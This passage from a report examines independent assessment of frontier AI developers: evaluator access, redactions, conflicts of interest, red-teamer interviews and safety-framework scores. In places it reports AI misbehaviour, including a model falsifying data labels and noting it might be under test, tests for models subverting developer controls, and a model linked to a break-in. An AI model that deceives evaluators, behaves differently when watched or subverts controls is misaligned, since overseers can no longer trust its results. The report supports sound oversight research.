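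Goodfire is harder to classify because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as an outside check in the same sense as a report that the assessor controls.

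Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. One possibility is a pooled fund that every developer pays into. A separate body would use the fund to hire assessors and assign them to companies, so an assessor would have no reason to please a particular developer in the hope of being hired again.

The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a similar system on factories in Gujarat, India, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Normally, each factory chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and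 the factories went on to pollute less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the central fund contributed. The repeat measurements may have been just as important, and they would be hard to copy in AI because a second team would need the same access as the first. Bank supervision also suggests that the source of the money matters less than who controls the appointment. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gets most of its budget from fees on the banks it supervises, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

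### Who picks the staff and the questions

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. A developer that lets outsiders examine unreleased models needs some check like this, but it could misuse the check to keep out a well-informed critic. Publishing how many people the assessor proposed and how many the developer rejected would make this easier to notice.

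Personal relationships can compromise an assessor even when the developer did not pick the individual people involved. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it followed the rules for accountants. Under those rules, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

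METR publicly found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not support the report's own conclusion, which is some evidence that these ties don't decide METR's findings. But outsiders can't tell whether friendship softened any of METR's other judgements. A strict rule against such ties might exclude many of the people who know enough to do the work. METR could at least keep staff with close ties to a company off its assessments of that company, and say when it can't.

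The choice of questions can limit an assessment even if the staff are beyond reproach. The first phase of METR's new alignment assessment at OpenAI focuses on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR would set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, but this phase would not find a fault that arose in a different run.

Apollo Research's pilot centres on four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. It follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims and report the results publicly.

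For this to work, the claims have to be precise. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that can be tested with evidence. The claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A company then combines such claims into a *safety case*, a structured argument that it is managing the risks of an activity adequately.

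Testing claims makes it clear what the assessor checked, but it can miss problems that no claim covers. If the health company claims that its assistant never exceeds the maximum doses in its guidelines, an assessor could confirm this without discovering that one of the guidelines is out of date. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that assessors should investigate more widely and look for "unknown unknowns". An assessor can do both if it keeps some time for questions of its own.

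### What the assessor can see

The experiments with planted flaws showed that some kinds of access, particularly permission to train a model, help testers find faults. Testers also need time. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research tested a near-final version for three days and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

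That is a more than 200-fold improvement, but 41 to 51 per cent of samples also included a statement from Astra that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, given this awareness and the short testing period. An assessor with more time could have built more realistic tests or compared the results with Astra's behaviour in everyday use at OpenAI.

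Embedding evaluators in an AI company is meant to let them examine its procedures as well as its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on those procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. Someone who receives only the finished model cannot examine the procedures.

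"Employee-like access" could mean many things, since employees don't all have the same access. Charnock and colleagues usefully define it as the access given to employees who do similar risk assessments, or to senior alignment researchers. The developer should grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the assessor the reason.

OpenAI's pilots do not meet this standard. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI does not offer to the public, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also review selected alignment tests, many transcripts from past runs and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI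 refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that OpenAI publicly promised Apollo Research access to selected public and unreleased models, relevant training data, monitoring systems and records of changes to training, as well as conversations with researchers. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". Nightingale, a non-profit safety group, judged this too little to assess the four claims.

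Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision during the discussions. The talks had not finished by 5 December, so OpenAI may still widen the access.

Chen's reply would be more convincing if OpenAI had described the access so modestly at the start. The announcement and Meinke's description do not strictly contradict each other, because one part of one model's training could involve several checkpoints, datasets and monitors. But two of the four claims concern testing and internal use, which go well beyond training. If the access stays as Meinke describes it, Apollo could perhaps reach a conclusion about the first claim but hardly about all four. Apollo had said earlier that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible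 embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It therefore accepted the work knowing that the terms were weak.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, particularly because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in that accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which OpenAI has plausibly done. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader and deeper access in early 2027, although the two have not settled the details.

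Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded assessors may come across more secrets than remote ones, sometimes by accident. They suggest vetting assessors, supervising their work, restricting what they can take off site and barring them from joining a competitor for a set period. They also argue that working on site can improve security, because sensitive material never has to leave the building.

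In an article for AVERI, Carly Tryens recommends a secure enclave, a closed computing environment where an auditor can analyse data without receiving a copy. This would work better for searching a million training transcripts than for interviewing the engineer who decided to ignore an alert. A developer that refuses access on security grounds should be able to explain why such measures are not enough.

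### Who can cut the report

Under the contract excerpts from 2025, assessors could use their work for non-commercial research but needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing or disclosing anything. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved several substantial reports. However, the published clause does not limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse.

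One of the excerpts also made all results from non-public models confidential, including results from versions and snapshots that OpenAI had not released by the proposed date of publication. Taken literally, this meant that an assessor who tested an early version would need permission to publish even after OpenAI had released the final one. If OpenAI shelved a model because it was unsafe, the results would stay confidential indefinitely unless OpenAI agreed otherwise. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ended after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model would probably be obsolete.

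The agreement's terms were also confidential, so an assessor could not freely explain the conditions it had accepted. The late-2026 terms are better in this respect. METR, Apollo and Transluce can all tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions, a right that Apollo calls *meta-transparency*. Under the older contract, Meinke could hardly have complained in public about the scope of Apollo's access.

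News reports sometimes blur how much control a developer has over an evaluator's report. EconoTimes wrote that OpenAI "may remove" confidential information from Apollo's report. Apollo itself, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, says that OpenAI may *request* redactions. These can include evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Much then depends on who decides whether a request is really about confidentiality.

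Blocking a report harms readers differently from secretly cutting passages from it. Suppose an assessor examines ten models, five of which have a serious fault, and finds the fault in four. If developers block the unfavourable reports, the public sees six favourable ones, one of them wrong. If they instead secretly cut the damaging passages, the public sees ten favourable reports, five of them wrong. Announcing each assessment before it begins, as Transluce and Apollo did, makes a blocked report easier to notice, and disclosing redactions protects readers against secret cuts.

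Disclosure does not replace the missing evidence. Anthropic cut material from the November study of research speed, and METR found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement, which is why its funding and personal ties matter so much.

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but some important facts may exist only in people's memories, such as why a team decided to let a test continue after an alert. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

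The restriction on Transluce is more serious. It can test at least one internal-only model but cannot publish any results about such models. OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal model, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

Those findings would still reach the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives an unredacted copy. This is a valuable safeguard because managers cannot keep the findings from their overseers, but it helps the public only if the committee acts.

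Constantin reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly allow this, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. The case for delay is weaker when the finding is that a company ignored its own rules, because outsiders cannot exploit that. Setting a deadline in advance would stop a slow fix from delaying a report indefinitely.

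### Who hears disputes

Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or it can go directly to the committee. Charnock and colleagues recommend that every developer have a similar route to a board or other oversight body, and that serious unresolved problems go to a government body. They also want a named senior employee to be accountable for the developer's response, and a public follow-up report on which recommendations the developer will adopt.

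All these arrangements still rely on the developer's goodwill. Gyges's most important criticism is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei compared embedded assessors with bank supervisors, but a bank that expels its supervisors breaks the law, while a developer that ends a voluntary assessment may suffer only bad publicity. Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check at all. METR cannot force Anthropic to do anything, but its published criticism can influence customers, investors and legislators.

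Assessors know this when they negotiate. They may lose access if they complain too loudly, but if they never complain, they may end up putting their names on a poor assessment. Apollo's public dispute with OpenAI will be an early sign of what happens to an assessor that objects.

### Proposed standards

Standard terms would save each assessor from negotiating alone. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside assessors' independence, their access and what they may disclose. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot, so that readers can compare them with those of other assessments.

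Other proposals grade assessments instead of setting a minimum. In January 2026 Charnock and another group of co-authors proposed three access levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the assessor sends inputs and sees outputs | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the assessor has partial access beyond ordinary use | Substantial |
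| AL3 | White-box: the assessor can examine the model's internals | Comprehensive |

Transluce's pilot seems closest to AL2, because its staff can read unedited reasoning and internal documents. The levels describe what an assessor can see but not whether it can publish. An assessor with AL3 access whose host can secretly cut the report would be less useful to the public than one with AL1 access and full editorial control.

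Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels that grade how much confidence an audit can justify. AAL-1, the lowest, involves audits of particular systems over a limited time. AAL-2 audits cover the company more broadly, use more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells the auditor. AAL-4, the highest, requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

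These levels of access are a useful check on a report's claims. METR reviewed Anthropic's misalignment argument using only the company's risk report, so its conclusions depended heavily on Anthropic's honesty and accuracy. Six METR employees working inside Anthropic can check more for themselves, but even they would struggle to detect a determined effort to hide something, since the company controls the systems they use.

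Charnock and colleagues think embedded assessments should eventually run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A pilot that lasts six weeks or four months cannot follow a model from early training to everyday use. The company also knows when the pilot is running and can behave better during that time. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits as one option for timing assessments. Inspectors in several other industries already work on site.

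Regulation is beginning to cover some outside assessment. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must have qualified independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, and must give them adequate access, information and time. The Code allows exceptions, for example when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search. It also leaves "adequate" open to interpretation, which is one reason to define access levels.

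Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass. But the law makes it harder for developers to go without an auditor, which no voluntary pilot can do.

### Researchers whom nobody invited

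Most people who find a flaw in an AI product have no agreement with its developer. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that the systems for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI lagged far behind those in software security. A researcher may not know where to send a report, and may break the product's terms of use by testing it. The developer could then suspend the researcher's account or threaten legal action.

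They propose a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules of conduct for researchers. A report would describe the flaw, the system and how to reproduce the result, so that the developer can check it quickly. They also want developers to run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and offer a *legal safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Many bug bounties cover only security flaws, or the few kinds of failure that a developer has chosen to reward.

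Their remaining proposal is shared infrastructure that would pass reports of a flaw to everyone it affects. Suppose a nurse discovers that the health company's assistant recommends a withdrawn dose, and two other companies use the same guideline. If the nurse reports it only to the health company, the others may never hear of it. A coordinating centre could alert all three companies and the guideline's supplier.

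A developer that offers a safe harbour can promise not to sue researchers, but it cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or another company from suing. It may also dispute whether a researcher acted in good faith, so the promise needs clear rules about what testers may do with personal data and how long they must wait before publishing. Still, a safe harbour would protect testers whom developers have no say in choosing and whose reports they have no contractual right to cut.

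## Interviews with red-teamers and reviews of published reports

Contracts and safe harbours define what red-teamers may do. Most of their actual work is confidential, so researchers have studied it by interviewing them and reading what developers publish.

### Who agreed to talk

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) is a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. It draws on interviews with 26 practitioners and participants and observations of three public red-teaming events. At least some of the interviews date from autumn 2023, when testers mostly attacked chatbots.

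*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to make a model misbehave. Fifteen were PhD students and three worked in industry. About 19 per cent of the 16 people invited from industry accepted, compared with about 32 per cent of the 60 others invited. The results therefore reflect universities more than companies.

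Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) got closer to company practice in *Organization Matters* by interviewing 17 people in China, including in-house red-teamers, contractors, a product manager and university researchers. More than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. Some participants recommended others, which tends to bring in people with similar experiences. None of the three samples is random, so a count such as "19 of 22" describes the people interviewed, not the profession.

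### Disputed definitions

Of the 22 dataset builders, 20 saw red-teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts. They wanted a high attack success rate, wide coverage and varied attacks. The other two treated it as a classification problem, in which someone decides what counts as harmful and then measures how accurately a program detects it. At the health company, the first group would look for new ways to get a dangerous dose out of the assistant, while the second would label a set of conversations and check whether a program could pick out the dangerous ones.

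The people Singh and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what red-teaming should include. In most exercises, organisers gather a group, give it access to a finished system, invite it to provoke bad behaviour and analyse the results. Practitioners who had done red-teaming in other fields often objected that prompting a model is only part of the job. One cybersecurity specialist said that the job "was not to attack models" but to tell an organisation that it needed a risk assessment. A red team in that tradition would ask why nobody at the health company was responsible for removing withdrawn guidelines, a problem that no prompt could reveal.

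Ren and colleagues found a similar split between contractors, who described themselves as stand-ins for hackers, and company staff, who also judged how systems and users responded. In several organisations the same people attacked the system and recommended fixes. This saves time, but one participant said testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults where the developers would expect them.

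### What the prompts leave out

Nineteen of the 22 dataset builders worked only with single prompts, although several recognised that real users hold conversations. A model may refuse a harmful request made outright but comply when the user's purpose emerges gradually. Ordinary mistakes can also depend on earlier messages. For example, a patient might mention kidney disease at the start of a chat and ask for a painkiller dose five messages later. A test of single questions cannot show whether the assistant's dose advice accounts for the disease.

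Ten of the 22 interviewees reused existing datasets and usually accepted the definitions of harm that came with them. One chose mainly prompts about illegal acts because they considered fake news about celebrities less serious. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a well-known test, after disagreeing with their labels. Such choices are reasonable, but later users who see only the final success rate will not know about them. These habits probably spread beyond the 22, since the researchers running the study chose whom to invite partly by how often others had downloaded or cited the person's work.

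Participants also found it hard to tell whether an attack had worked. Some answers began with a refusal and then gave harmful information, and others gave fictional bomb-making instructions. One participant was unsure how to label prompts about smoking cannabis because the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked. None of the 22 participants had red-teamed language models with an expert from outside computer science, though one pointed out that only a professional could judge whether instructions for making a poison gas were accurate.

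People often describe their work as more orderly than it was. To limit this, the researchers read each participant's papers and dataset descriptions before the interviews and asked about specific decisions. The finding about single prompts is fairly secure because anyone can check it against the published datasets. Participants' explanations of their choices are harder to verify.

### When managers do not want the findings

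Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described red-teaming that began only after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive rework and a missed launch date. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win.

Another contractor's team tested weather-prediction software and found that they could interrupt its core functions. Managers at first liked the fake disaster reports the team had generated and thought they might be useful for social media promotion. Once the managers understood what the attack implied, they ordered the team to stop. The contractor said that the defenders could not fix the flaw, which was part of the system's basic design.

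In these two cases, people with the power to act already knew what the testers had found or might find, so better communication would not have helped. The testers also had little standing to insist on action. One government project set six junior red-teamers against 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

Some exercises had little chance of producing an unwelcome finding. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in its industry, because regulators would target the worst.

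Ren and colleagues reported the interviewees' accounts but not the managers', and the weather company may have repaired its software after the contractors left. Rules on sensitive terms are also a particular feature of Chinese regulation. But the pressure to go easy on the defenders closely matches the failures that the Defense Science Board listed in 2003, so the interviewees are less likely to have been merely airing grievances. The interviews are good evidence that managers sometimes suppress findings, but they don't show how often this happens.

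Singh and colleagues point out that participants in public red-teaming events can test only systems that companies have already built, and have no say in the design. The organisers of the 2023 challenge at DEF CON published the harmful conversations as an open dataset, which became the basis of a bug bounty the next year. Other researchers could use the findings, but neither the dataset nor the bounty obliged the developers to fix anything.

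### Nine disclosures and one complete fraction

Kaur reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published about their models between 2023 and May 2025. Most were system cards or technical reports, in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Only one harm rate in the nine documents had an exact numerator and denominator. This was presumably the Claude 2 figure of four prompts out of 328, although Kaur does not say so. None reported how strongly the outcomes of related prompts were correlated.

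The missing counts matter because a percentage alone does not show how precise it is. If the health company reports that its assistant handled 97.3 per cent of dangerous requests safely, that could mean 36 out of 37 or 973 out of 1,000. In the first case, the 95 per cent interval for the failure rate runs from 0.1 to 14 per cent, and in the second from about 1.8 to 3.9 per cent.

Kaur calls the review preliminary and leaves the full audit to a later paper, so readers cannot yet check how the nine documents were chosen or what counted as a result. The newest document is 18 months old, and current system cards are much longer.

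More recent writers still complain about missing details. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes many red-teaming campaigns as closed exercises that produce only terse summaries in system cards. The summaries rarely include a baseline, such as how far the same people would have got with an ordinary web search. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends that developers specify what kind of attacker each test is meant to represent. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), no model report has met the criteria of STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests.

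### What twelve safety frameworks promise

A system card describes tests that a developer has already run, whereas a safety framework sets out what the developer intends to do about severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion scores 0 per cent if the framework never mentions it, 10 for a bare acknowledgement, 50 for a moderately detailed commitment and 100 for an exemplary one. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". The researchers weighted the criteria and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

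Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI at 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not making commitments that a competitor has already made.

Scores for *open-ended red-teaming*, which looks for unknown kinds of risk instead of testing for a fixed list, were far lower. The table shows these scores alongside some related commitments.

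| Commitment | Companies scoring above 0% | Highest score |
|---|---|---:|
| Open-ended red-teaming by the company's own staff before release | Amazon, G42, NVIDIA | 10% |
| Open-ended red-teaming by outsiders before release | Amazon | 10% |
| Using red-team findings to update the company's account of how harm could occur | NVIDIA | 10% |
| Not interfering with the findings of evaluations | None | 0% |
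| Looking for new kinds of risk after release | Nine of the 12 | 50% |
| Involving external auditors | All except NVIDIA | 90% |

Open-ended red-teaming by outsiders makes up only 1.5 per cent of the total score, so a company could improve its ranking considerably without promising any. Some commitments have also become weaker. In an earlier version of its framework, Google DeepMind said it would update its safety cases through red-teaming and revised threat models. In the next version, it said it might update them if monitoring after release made this necessary.

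Scores like these depend on judgement, but Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780, so a reader who disagrees with a score can see how it was reached. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third. Their scores for Anthropic are out of date because the company replaced its framework in February 2026.

Companies can do this work and still score low. Anthropic scored zero on both kinds of open-ended red-teaming, although it had published a large open-ended exercise in 2022. Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for it because Anthropic's framework does not commit the company to repeating it. Companies also have a legal reason to promise little, since California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Companies can also do less than they promise. xAI had promised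 to share its evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card.

### Poor reporting and poor testing

A missing denominator is almost certainly a fault in the report, because whoever calculated the percentage must have known how many prompts there were. Other omissions are harder to interpret. Some entries in Kaur's proposed reporting template need separate experiments, such as running the attacks on a positive control, although Kaur says that developers already hold all the data the template requires. A developer that leaves these entries blank may never have run the experiments, in which case the testing was poor as well.

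A brief public report can also rest on thorough private work. Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public disclosure for outside assessments: nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They assume the developer receives the full findings at every level. Someone who scored only the public documents would rate the same assessment very differently depending on the level the parties chose.

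A poor test can also be well reported. The health company could publish every count that Kaur asks for and report no failures in 520 prompts, none of which mentioned a child. A careful reader might notice the gap if the company also published the prompts. But readers would learn that a manager had stopped the test early, as the weather company's manager did, only if the report said so. Interviews and assessors with access to internal records can uncover such events.

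### The charge of performance

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues asked in the title of a paper whether red-teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theatre is protection that reassures people without making them much safer. They accepted that companies might be using red-teaming effectively in private, but argued that presenting it as an answer to every risk came close to security theatre. According to a summary by Ren and colleagues, Feffer's group recommended that organisations define the goal of each exercise, base it on a realistic threat, and decide in advance how they will report and act on the findings.

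The charge fits some of what the interviewees described. If a manager wants the defenders to win, or testers are allowed to look only for listed words, the company can say it red-teamed the product even though the exercise was unlikely to change it. The frameworks do little to protect outsiders from this, since none of the 12 companies promises not to interfere with findings.

The charge that red-teaming is only for show is wrong as a general claim, though. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests, and it repaired the flaws that US government testers found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Neither decision would make sense if the testing were only for show. Published cases like these cannot establish how often testing changes a product, and the release of the flattering GPT-4o update shows that a company can run real tests and still go ahead despite a real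 warning.
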